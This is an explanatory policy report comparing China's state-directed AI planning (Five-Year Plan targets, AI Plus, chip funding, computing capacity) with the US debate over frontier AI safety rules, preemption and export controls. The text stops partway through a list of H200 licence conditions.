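# China's AI development strategy and the US debate over AI safety requirements: how each works and what is known about who is ahead

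## Two governments, two approaches, and the terms needed to compare them

China and the United States build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models, but their governments approach AI differently. In China, the Communist Party and the central government publish goals for AI and direct money, regulators and local officials towards them. In the United States, private companies lead development, and much of public policy is still a debate over what those companies should have to test, report or fix. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI, though a few states have passed their own laws. The White House prefers voluntary arrangements.

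China comes up constantly in the US debate over AI safety requirements. Opponents often argue that the requirements would slow American developers and raise their costs, that Chinese developers would not face the same burden, and that the US would lose its lead as a result. Whether this race argument holds depends on facts about both countries, including what Chinese rules require and how large the American lead is, and on the meaning of several terms that people in the debate use loosely.

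### The basic terms

A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. Lawmakers need a fixed threshold, and they have usually based it on **compute**, the computing power used to train or run a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or **FLOPs**, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A leading AI chip of that year could perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so one chip would have needed roughly 3,200 years to reach the threshold. A cluster of 25,000 such chips, running at 40% of top speed, would have needed about 116 days.

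A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer can work out a model's compute before training starts. But two models trained with the same compute can differ a good deal in what they can do. President Donald Trump's administration chose a different test in June 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet on an executive order, companies may assess their models against a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the results identify the "covered frontier models". A model could exceed the compute threshold without being covered under the benchmark, or the reverse.

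An **open-weight model** is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A well-known example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such a model, run it privately and train it further. This appeals to researchers and to businesses with sensitive data, but the developer cannot recall the model or see how people use it. Some safety duties, such as monitoring users for misuse, are therefore impractical when the model runs on other people's machines.

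A **safety framework** is a document in which an AI developer sets out which dangers it tests for, the thresholds at which it will act, and what it will do then. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published an early one in 2023. The company promised to tighten security and safeguards once a model could substantially help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

**Pre-release testing** means that a government or another outside body evaluates a model before the public can use it. For example, a developer might give government specialists access some weeks before launch to test whether the model finds and exploits software flaws. The US has a voluntary federal framework for this testing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised the framework in August 2026 without releasing the text.

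**Preemption** means that federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). If California had a law on how developers must test their models, the state could not enforce it during that time.

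Whether federal law should override state AI laws, known as preemption, is a separate question from how strict the federal rule should be. Someone could support preemption because they want less regulation or because they want a single strong regulator. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also put AI companies under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and let the federal government block models it judged unsafe.

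### Safety, speech and consumer protection

A **technical safety requirement** obliges a developer to test, document, secure, report on or limit a model because of dangers in what the model can do. These dangers include help with weapons, attacks on computer systems, and models acting outside their developers' control. "AI regulation" is a much broader term, and two other kinds of rule it covers are most often confused with safety requirements.

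One kind of rule governs what a model may say. Chinese regulators require public chatbots to keep to the Party's political line. The US has a milder rule of this type that applies only to models the government buys, so a company with no federal customers can ignore it. The law firm Skadden's briefing *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a requirement that these models reflect "objective truth" and avoid ideological bias. Neither country's rule has much to do with catastrophic misuse, and a company can fully satisfy China's with a model that nobody has tested for hacking ability.

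The other kind is consumer protection, which covers deception, unfair terms, privacy, and harm to individual users, including children. In the US, much of it falls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in every industry. The terms overlap here as well. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry coalition, hoped the next Congress would focus more on consumer protection and on access to the benefits of technology. Both are reasonable goals for AI policy, but a law that achieved them could still leave frontier developers with no duty to test for anything dangerous.

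These categories overlap somewhat. A rule that a model must refuse to explain how to make nerve gas restricts what the model says, but its purpose is technical safety. A rule's purpose is a better guide to its category than its form. The distinction matters most when counting rules. Counting every content rule makes China look heavily regulated, and counting every state law on chatbots or deepfakes does the same for the US. Neither total measures how much a developer must do about dangerous capabilities.

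### Who decides

In China, the Party leadership, headed by General Secretary Xi Jinping, sets the direction. The State Council, the country's cabinet, turns that direction into national plans, including the 2017 AI plan and the 2025 AI Plus programme. Ministries fill in the detail. The National Development and Reform Commission handles economic planning and large investments, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturing and chips, and the Ministry of Science and Technology supports research. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and checks chatbots, and companies must file public generative AI services with it. The CAC is also a Party office, so it answers directly to the political leadership.

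Authority is more scattered in the United States. The president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but the next president can cancel the order, and an order cannot by itself displace state law. Congress can pass laws that override state law and that a new president cannot cancel, but so far it has mostly produced proposals. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers in September 2026. States can pass their own laws unless Congress stops them, and California and New York have enacted safety laws for frontier developers.

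The federal government's specialist evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and by November the unit had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most documents still call it CAISI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the unit receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. In the same article, two former officials said the White House had recently asked the unit's staff to report informally to a White House office.

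The White House now also has a task force, the Super Intelligence Force or SI Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC lead it, and that its members include the vice president and the defense secretary. The federal government is still deciding what it should be responsible for, and the task force has 120 days to answer that question and describe the risks and opportunities of AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study at its first official meeting on the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

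### A strategy on one side and a debate on the other

"China's strategy" and "the US debate" are different kinds of things. The US also has a strategy, and Chinese officials also disagree with one another, though mostly out of public view.

That strategy followed the reversal of Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, which was the first broad federal attempt at safety requirements for frontier models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training models above the 10²⁶ line had to notify the government, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. They did not need permission to release a model. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he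 signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to write a new plan.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. White & Case's *White House unveils comprehensive AI strategy* lists the plan's three pillars: accelerating AI innovation, building American AI infrastructure, and leading in international AI diplomacy and security. The first covers deregulation, research and adoption. The second covers data centres, electricity and chip factories, and the third includes selling American AI to allies and keeping advanced technology from rivals. Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) summarises the aim as American supremacy in a race with China.

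The plan is mostly a list of instructions to federal agencies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector. The White House conceded in the plan that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", recommended a research programme on interpretability and control, and gave CAISI a role in building better evaluations, but it did not impose a general testing requirement on developers.

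The Trump administration's position on state AI laws hardened. In July 2025 the White House wanted agencies to weigh a state's AI rules when handing out discretionary funds, but said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. By December 2025 Trump had signed an order aimed at the variety of state rules. In March 2026 he proposed a national framework under which, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), federal law would preempt state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Congress has not enacted it.

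China has binding rules as well as plans, and some scholars think the two belong together. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues this in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum on the planning document for 2026 to 2030. She describes two methods in the plan. Under "trigger-based" regulation, officials let a technology develop and step in quickly when a concrete risk appears. Under "sandbox" regulation, they write special rules for a limited area so that products such as driverless taxis can operate legally. Zhang acknowledges that the first method can produce sharp swings that frighten investors. Her best evidence for the second is that robotaxis run in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six that have commercial service in the US. This supports her argument for cars, but it is weaker evidence for frontier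 models because they don't need road permits.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, in the same forum, finds the two countries' plans more alike than their reputations suggest. Both treat AI as central to strategic competition, aim to speed up its development and spread, and favour open models despite the safety risks. He sees the largest difference in the role of the state. The American plan tries to remove barriers for private companies, while the Chinese plan calls on the government to build up domestic chips, computing networks and a market for data. Chorzempa rightly compares plan with plan. Many looser comparisons set Beijing's stated ambitions against Washington's actual disorder, which makes China look more effective than the evidence may warrant. The opposite mistake is to assume that China has no AI rules because its government is so keen on growth,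 which supports the race argument before anyone has looked at what those rules require.

### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

- **July 2017:** China's State Council publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan.
- **October 2022:** The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- **August 2023:** China's interim rules for public generative AI services take effect.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
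- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Biden's order.
- **20 January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1.
- **23 January 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179.
- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- **August 2025:** China's State Council sets out the AI Plus programme.
- **September 2025:** California enacts a safety law for frontier developers.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs an order against differing state AI laws.
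- **December 2025:** New York enacts its own frontier safety law.
- **March 2026:** China adopts its fifteenth Five-Year Plan.
- **March 2026:** The White House proposes a national legislative framework for AI.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump orders a voluntary framework for early government access to frontier models.
- **August 2026:** The White House finalises that framework.
- **29 September 2026:** Trump and six companies sign a voluntary safety accord.
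- **4 October 2026:** Trump announces the SI Force.
- **November 2026:** Democrats win the majority that they will take over in January 2027.
- **December 2026:** The SI Force's 120-day reporting period is still running.

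## How Chinese plans turn national goals into AI targets

Each level of government makes the Party's broad aims for AI more detailed, until a city official or the manager of a state-owned company has a specific task. Few of the resulting plans work like laws. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, describes a "call-and-response" in which the leadership signals that a technology is a priority, and officials, companies and investors start their own projects because they expect to gain from it.

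### From the Party leadership to the local official

The Party's Central Committee starts each cycle by issuing recommendations for the next Five-Year Plan. In autumn 2025, these included a call to "advance the 'AI Plus' initiative across the board", according to Xinhua's *China moves forward with its "AI Plus" initiative* (2025). AI Plus is the national programme for spreading AI through industry, services and government. The government must follow the recommendations when it writes the plan, but most of the numbers are set in later documents.

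The national legislature adopted that plan in March 2026. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation of the text, has 20 headline indicators for the economy and society. Eight are binding, including carbon emissions per unit of GDP and grain production capacity. The other 12 are "anticipatory", meaning the government expects to reach them but does not require it. None of the 20 is about AI. The closest is an anticipatory indicator for core digital industries' share of GDP, which planners expect to rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030.

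The government divides up the work on binding goals and assigns responsibility for each part. For industrial development, which includes most of the AI measures, it promises only to create favourable policies and rely on them to produce results. So although the plan covers AI at length, no official has a binding national AI target to meet.

The State Council adds programmes such as AI Plus, which it mentioned in its 2024 work report. In August 2025 it issued "opinions" on how to carry out the programme (State Council, 2025). The Five-Year Plan, which ranks higher, incorporated AI Plus seven months later, so the documents don't always appear in order of rank. The opinions instruct ministries and provincial governments but don't legally bind private companies. They name the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) as coordinator and leave room to adapt to local conditions.

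Ministries add numerical targets to the national goals. The industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other bodies issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which sets 2027 targets of 1,000 industrial AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), 100 datasets, 500 typical uses and 1,000 benchmark companies. The Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) covers schools and universities, and the National Development and Reform Commission (2025) wrote a plan for energy with the National Energy Administration. Targets like these are easy to count, but a ministry can partly meet them by choosing which companies and uses to put on its list.

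Provinces often promise more than the national target. One example is Chongqing, a southwestern city with the rank of a province. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) set a target for adoption of AI devices and agents to pass 70% in 2026, a year before the national date, and 80% in 2027. The city's next plan, Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), targets over 90% adoption and a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan in 2030. Provinces must send their development plans to the NDRC, which checks that they fit the national one. This check is probably better at catching provinces that neglect a national priority than those that promise too much.

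The manufacturing plan "encourages" rather than requires state-owned companies under the central government to try AI early and to offer large-scale settings for its use. That encouragement is hard to ignore because the agency that supervises these companies co-signed the plan, and the Party or the State Council appoints their leaders.

Finally, performance reviews encourage officials to pursue national goals that are not formally binding. Under the Five-Year Plan, every region and department must report its progress to the Party leadership, and the Party promises a "more precise and scientific" way of assessing officials. AI has no stated weight in those assessments, but Sheehan argues that officials expect better marks and faster promotion if they do something for a priority technology. He collected examples from the months after the 2017 AI plan: a district police bureau in Beijing spent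 2.75 million yuan on software to track people on camera, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund. These career incentives reward visible activity whether or not it is useful.

### What planners want AI for

The Five-Year Plan ties AI to economic, technological, security and diplomatic objectives, with different measures for each.

| Objective | AI measures in the plan |
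|---|---|
| Productivity and an ageing workforce | AI in design, production and operations; robots for dangerous work and jobs with labour shortages; assisted diagnosis in local clinics; AI in elderly care |
| Technological independence | AI chips and basic software; new model designs; training datasets; a hardware and software ecosystem under domestic control |
| Security | AI for policing, disaster warning and internet control; registration and assessment of algorithms; unmanned and "intelligent" combat forces |
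| International influence | A World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization; an AI platform within the Belt and Road Initiative; open-source projects; help for developing countries |

Productivity gets the most attention. Planners want output per worker to grow faster than GDP as the workforce ages. In *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan*, Gruzer (2026) cites a World Health Organization estimate that people over 60 will make up 28% of the population by 2040, and expects robots to ease labor shortages in farming and textiles.

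The same policy could make unemployment worse. Gruzer also cites an estimate that about 70 million Chinese jobs are at high risk from AI, and puts youth unemployment at 15.6% in May 2026. China can have both a labour shortage and high youth unemployment because many graduates don't want the farm and factory jobs that older workers leave. If AI replaces junior office work sooner than robots replace farm labour, it will hurt graduates, who already have trouble finding work. The State Council's opinions include a sentence on assessing the risk to employment and steering innovation towards fields that create jobs. A Chinese court ruled in 2025 that adopting AI was not, on its own, a valid reason to dismiss someone, and Beijing's labour bureau published the decision as a model case.

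Adopting AI through AI Plus is partly a way for China to reach technological independence, alongside the government's direct support for chips. According to Xinhua's summary of an official textbook on the Party recommendations, China still has shortcomings in fundamental theory and key technologies, and should use its factories, large market and many possible uses for AI to improve the technology through practice. On this view, a steel mill that buys a Chinese model and runs it on Chinese chips gives both suppliers revenue and experience.

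### What the 70% and 90% targets count

The best-known numbers in Chinese AI policy come from the AI Plus opinions. In the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the 2027 target is that the "penetration rate of new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents will exceed 70%". The translation uses "adoption rate" for the 2030 target of 90%. But the State Council's original, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), uses the same term, 普及率, for both years. Its 2027 target, 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超70%, more literally refers to the penetration rate of "applications such as" new-generation smart terminals and agents. The government's English summary on gov.cn omits "applications such as", which makes the category sound more closed than it is.

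Smart terminals are devices with AI built in. The State Council's examples are connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. Its opinions give no formula for the rate, so it is unclear whether the 70% refers to people, households, companies or devices sold. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, found no guidance on how officials would measure it. If 700,000 people in a city of a million own an AI phone, and 2,000 of the city's 10,000 companies use an agent, the rate is 70% when counting people and 20% when counting companies.

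Commentators have filled the gap differently. Digital Watch's *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption* reports the goal as 70% of the population using AI, and Gruzer as 70% penetration "in key sectors". Neither version appears in the text. National standards that three government bodies introduced in 2026 may provide part of the answer. China Electronics News reports that they define AI terminals, grade them and specify how to test them. The standards could settle which phones count, but not what the 70% is a percentage of, and the newspaper does not link them to the target.

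Official figures published in late 2026 differ widely for the same reason. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports that the NDRC put AI penetration in key industries above 80%. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) gives a rate of over 50% for generative AI, based on users. Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) quotes an industry ministry official as saying that just over 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI. All three figures could be accurate because they measure different things, but none is the rate in the target. If the government announces in 2027 that it has passed 70%, the claim will mean little unless it also publishes how it calculated the figure.

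Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats the numerical targets as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. That seems right, and it explains why the State Council could leave the targets so vague. It also means that foreign politicians misread the targets when they quote them as a forecast of Chinese adoption.

### An example: the 2026 software plan

Plans for the software industry show how a broad goal is turned into more specific targets. In its recommendations, the Party said only that China should apply AI in industrial development. The Five-Year Plan lists operating systems, databases, compilers and industrial software as products that China needs to make itself, and it promotes AI agents in software and information services. In the AI Plus opinions, the State Council asked software companies to redesign their products around AI and to develop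 "Agent as a Service", in which customers rent an agent from a provider.

China's industry ministry turned national goals into targets for the software sector in September 2026. *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (Yan, 2026) reports that the ministry wants AI coding tools and development platforms to reach more than 20,000 major software companies by 2028. It also wants 100 benchmark applications of agent-based software across key industries and at least five high-quality open-source projects. By 2030, it expects AI upgrades across all critical software systems and internationally competitive open-source communities.

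These targets are much clearer than the 70% figure, because an official can at least list 20,000 companies. They still leave some room for interpretation. A company where every programmer works with an AI agent might count the same as one with a few trial licences, and the count of 100 applications depends on what the ministry accepts as a "benchmark".

Below the ministry level, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building a national test base for AI in industrial software in Jinan, Shandong province, according to Xinhua. The base is one of more than 30 that the government has set up to try out AI applications, and it is part of AI Plus generally, not the September plan. Its staff will work on software for design, production control and business management, and they plan 20 demonstration projects. One problem they have to solve is that developers of industrial software often don't understand the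 factories that will use it.

### The 2017 plan and its milestones

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 was the first national plan devoted to AI. It had milestones for three dates:

| Date | Position in the world | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
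| 2025 | Major advances in basic theory; world-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The core AI industry has grown faster than planned. According to Global Times, it had passed 1.2 trillion yuan by December 2026, three times the 2025 milestone and already above the one for 2030. Part of this growth may reflect how officials define the "core", since the industry has changed a great deal since 2017. In March 2026 the head of the NDRC said that related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the same figure as in the original plan.

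The milestones about China's position are harder to judge. "Level with the most advanced countries" would overstate its position in 2020, at least in language models. OpenAI released GPT-3 that year, and no Chinese developer had a comparable model until 2021. The 2025 milestone looks partly met. DeepSeek's R1 was among the best open-weight models when it came out in January 2025, which fits the goal of leading in some technologies. But the official textbook from the end of that year still listed fundamental theory as a weakness, so by the Party's own account the goal for theory had not been fully met.

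It is uncertain how much of this the plan caused. Sheehan, who followed its effects at the time, believes it brought a real increase in start-ups and academic research. He also points out that governments sometimes claim credit for changes that would have happened anyway, and that the plan's effects cannot be fully separated from such changes.

### The most capable AI or the widest use

Analysts disagree about what Beijing wants most from AI. It may want the most capable models and eventually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Or it may be more interested in putting ordinary AI into as many factories, offices and public services as possible. This matters to the American debate because the idea of a race to AGI assumes that China is also trying to build it.

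Most of the published evidence suggests that the government's priority is wide use of AI. AI Plus sets targets for devices and agents, and the government has no comparable target for model capability. Sheehan notes that the State Council does not present AGI as the source of the changes it expects and gives frontier models relatively little attention. He considers this significant because AI Plus is likely to be the Party's largest effort to direct scarce money, chips and talent.

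*Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (Chen, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, goes further and calls the Five-Year Plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Chinese developers had made seven of the world's 28 leading language models that March, so Chen expected more enthusiasm. He attributes the caution to fear of job losses and thinks state money is going to industrial automation ahead of cutting-edge research.

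Chen's word "subdued" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan, which calls for AI in mines, schools, hospitals and tax offices. In the DigiChina forum on the plan, Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the document, against six in its 2021 predecessor, and Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute described AI as the organising logic of a broad industrial transformation. Chen is right that AI does not appear in the headline indicators. He is also right if he means frontier research, which gets far less space than applications.

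The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) also sees deployment as the priority, but as a route to dominance. *China's plan to scale its way to AI dominance*, published on the institute's commentary site, The Strategist, compares the plan with China's policy for electric vehicles, batteries and solar panels. In those industries the state supported deployment at scale until domestic companies led the market. The comparison works well for robots and AI devices, which get cheaper as factories make more of them, but less well for frontier models. Wider use brings in revenue and sometimes data, but does not by itself make a model more capable. Training a better model takes a great deal of compute, and American export controls limit China's access to the best chips. The article acknowledges that success will depend partly on breakthroughs in chips.

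Some evidence supports the other reading. The Five-Year Plan calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" and for feasibility studies of ultra-large computing clusters, and it lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" among its research projects. The 2017 goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 would be hard to reach with second-rate models. Sheehan also notes that Julian Gewirtz, another China analyst, has suggested that the public focus on applications could hide a real focus on AGI. Sheehan cannot rule this out, and published plans alone are not enough to do so.

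The verbs in a Chinese plan are a fair guide to priority, and "explore" is one of the weaker ones. Planners aim to "explore" general AI and study whether large clusters are feasible, but to "fully implement" AI Plus. Unless there is a large secret programme, the government seems to be aiming mainly for wide use of AI for now, while keeping AGI open as a possibility.

Chinese companies can have different aims from those the plans emphasise. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company is trying to build AGI. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) quotes an official slogan that describes the arrangement: the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. China can therefore have companies at the frontier of AI even if the state mainly wants useful applications.

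### Where the chain fails

Vague targets make failure hard to detect. Arcesati asks how anyone will know whether AI Plus has worked, and suggests measuring output per worker in each industry instead of counting installed robots. This would be a much better test, but it is slower and gives officials less to take credit for. A mayor can open a robot demonstration centre this year, while a productivity gain may take five years to appear and then be hard to attribute to anyone.

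Money is another weak point. Call-and-response policies worked in the 2010s because local governments could afford to respond. Sheehan cites figures showing that government revenue fell from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, largely because of lower land sales and stagnant tax revenue. Some local governments have delayed paying staff. Sheehan also points out that Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and other rich cities, where most AI companies are, are in better shape. If they can show that AI pays for itself, private companies elsewhere may adopt it without subsidies. Poorer provinces would still have little money to meet their ambitious targets.

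Provinces also duplicate each other's work. Writing in the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes how local governments raced to build data centres to meet their digital targets, often without checking the power supply or whether anyone needed the capacity. The same could happen with devices. China Electronics News (2026) reports that Zhejiang wants its larger AI-device companies to earn over 500 billion yuan in revenue by 2027, while Shandong wants about 400 billion yuan from the same industry in 2026. Both provinces are promoting AI phones, computers and wearables. Both could succeed if demand grows quickly enough, but otherwise each will have reason to subsidise its own companies instead of letting them close.

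National planners try to address this problem in the Five-Year Plan, which includes measures to coordinate where data centres go and to avoid "excessive, redundant, and ineffective planning". But the performance system rewards officials more for a new local project than for leaving it to a neighbouring province.

Too many companies selling similar products can lead to price wars, and Chinese AI developers had one in May 2024. ByteDance offered its Doubao model far below the usual price. Alibaba then cut the price of one model by 97%, and Baidu made two of its models free within hours. Carmakers have had similar price wars for years, so if ASPI is right that Beijing is repeating the electric-vehicle model, it may be repeating the price wars too. Low prices encourage adoption, which AI Plus measures, but leave developers with less money to train better models. The Five-Year Plan addresses "vicious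 competition" through capacity monitoring, price controls and industry self-discipline, but these measures are in the chapter on traditional industries and contain nothing specific to AI.

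## Chips, computing power and money

Chinese AI developers are short of advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best ones and has them made in Taiwan. The US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. The Chinese government is trying to get its developers more computing power now while building an industry that can make the chips at home.

### What the state pays for

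The largest pool of state money for chips is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, nicknamed the Big Fund. The Ministry of Finance, state banks and other state investors have put about 687 billion yuan into it since 2014, half of that in 2024. The fund buys shares in companies that make chips, memory and equipment, so AI developers benefit only if those companies make products they can use. In January 2025 it also helped set up a 60 billion yuan fund for AI companies. The Big Fund helped SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to expand, but SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it is barred from selling them to China. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened cases against several of the fund's executives.

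The government helps more directly through national computing hubs. Since 2022, its Eastern Data, Western Computing programme has steered new data centres towards eight hub regions, several of them in the west, where land and electricity are cheap. Central planners choose the regions, while telecoms operators, cloud companies and local governments pay for most of the buildings and chips. A year into the programme, China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). The western hubs are far from most users, which matters little for training a model but slows down apps that must respond immediately. Many sites are also too small, or their equipment too mixed, for frontier training, which takes tens of thousands of closely connected chips.

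Cities subsidise computing through vouchers, which a start-up can use to pay part of its bill at an approved data centre. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers in July 2025. They help small companies, but the total would buy only about 4,500 of Huawei's newest AI chips at $20,000 each, the price assumed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Some western provinces reportedly also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips, which partly offsets the chips' heavy power use.

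The government also uses public spending to support Chinese chipmakers. In late 2025, officials reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and added Huawei and another Chinese designer, Cambricon, to a list of approved suppliers for public bodies. This gives Chinese chipmakers guaranteed sales, but buyers may get less computing power for their money.

Private companies have more choice, though officials put pressure on them too. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in one of its chips, and that September it reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a different Nvidia chip. Switching to Chinese chips makes developers' work harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts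 that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

### The 2026 plan for electronics

On 15 September 2026 the industry ministry and the state planning agency published a plan for electronics manufacturing up to 2030, one of the sector plans that follow from the Five-Year Plan. According to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026), the plan's top priority for basic industrial strength is "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits". The chain covers design software, materials, equipment, manufacturing, packaging and testing. Planners want better processors, denser memory, more advanced manufacturing, and AI clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

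The numerical targets are for the whole electronics industry. Revenue should exceed 30 trillion yuan by 2030, and companies should spend 3.5% of revenue on research and development. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 9.41 trillion yuan, up 18.5% on a year earlier. If the full year comes to about 20 trillion, growth of 11% a year would meet the revenue target. China could achieve that growth by selling more phones and car electronics, without solving its problem with AI chips.

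Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the worst problems are in lithography machines, design software, and high-end materials and components. He said Chinese alternatives exist in many other parts of the chain but perform less well.

### What 2,185 EFLOPS means

China's official measure of its AI computing power is "intelligent computing" capacity. Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) puts it at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, where one EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) gives 2,592 EFLOPS for the end of September, up 146% in a year.

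Neither report gives the precision of the arithmetic, meaning how many bits each number has, and this makes a huge difference. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, twice as many with 8-bit numbers, and only about 7% as many with ordinary 32-bit numbers. The June figure could therefore equal:

- 1.1 million H100s, if officials counted 8-bit operations;
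- 2.2 million, if they counted 16-bit operations;
- 33 million, if they counted 32-bit operations.

The 16-bit reading fits independent estimates best. But official sources don't always use the same precision, and Hanso reports that the hub programme had a target of 300 EFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic.

There is also no official US total to compare it with. Independent researchers usually count chips and convert them into **H100-equivalents** by dividing each chip's top speed by that of an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses speeds for 8-bit arithmetic. A national capacity figure may include idle chips, and it leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Independent counts can be too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their Chinese data as a lower bound because they can verify only some of the systems.

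### How US export controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. A company needs a licence to send China a chip above a certain performance level, and until 2026 BIS would normally refuse licences for the strongest chips, a policy called a "presumption of denial". BIS scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. Since 2023 the main threshold has been 4,800, and an H100 scores about 15,800. The controls also cover chipmaking machines and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

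The Trump administration tightened the rules and then loosened them. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for Nvidia's H20, a slower chip that the company had designed to stay within the limits on sales to China. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the next quarter. In May the administration dropped a Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. That summer it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would allow the much stronger H200.

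The H200 rule took effect on 15 January 2026. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application individually if the chip scores below 21,000 and moves data to and from memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. The exporter must show that:

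- American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips;
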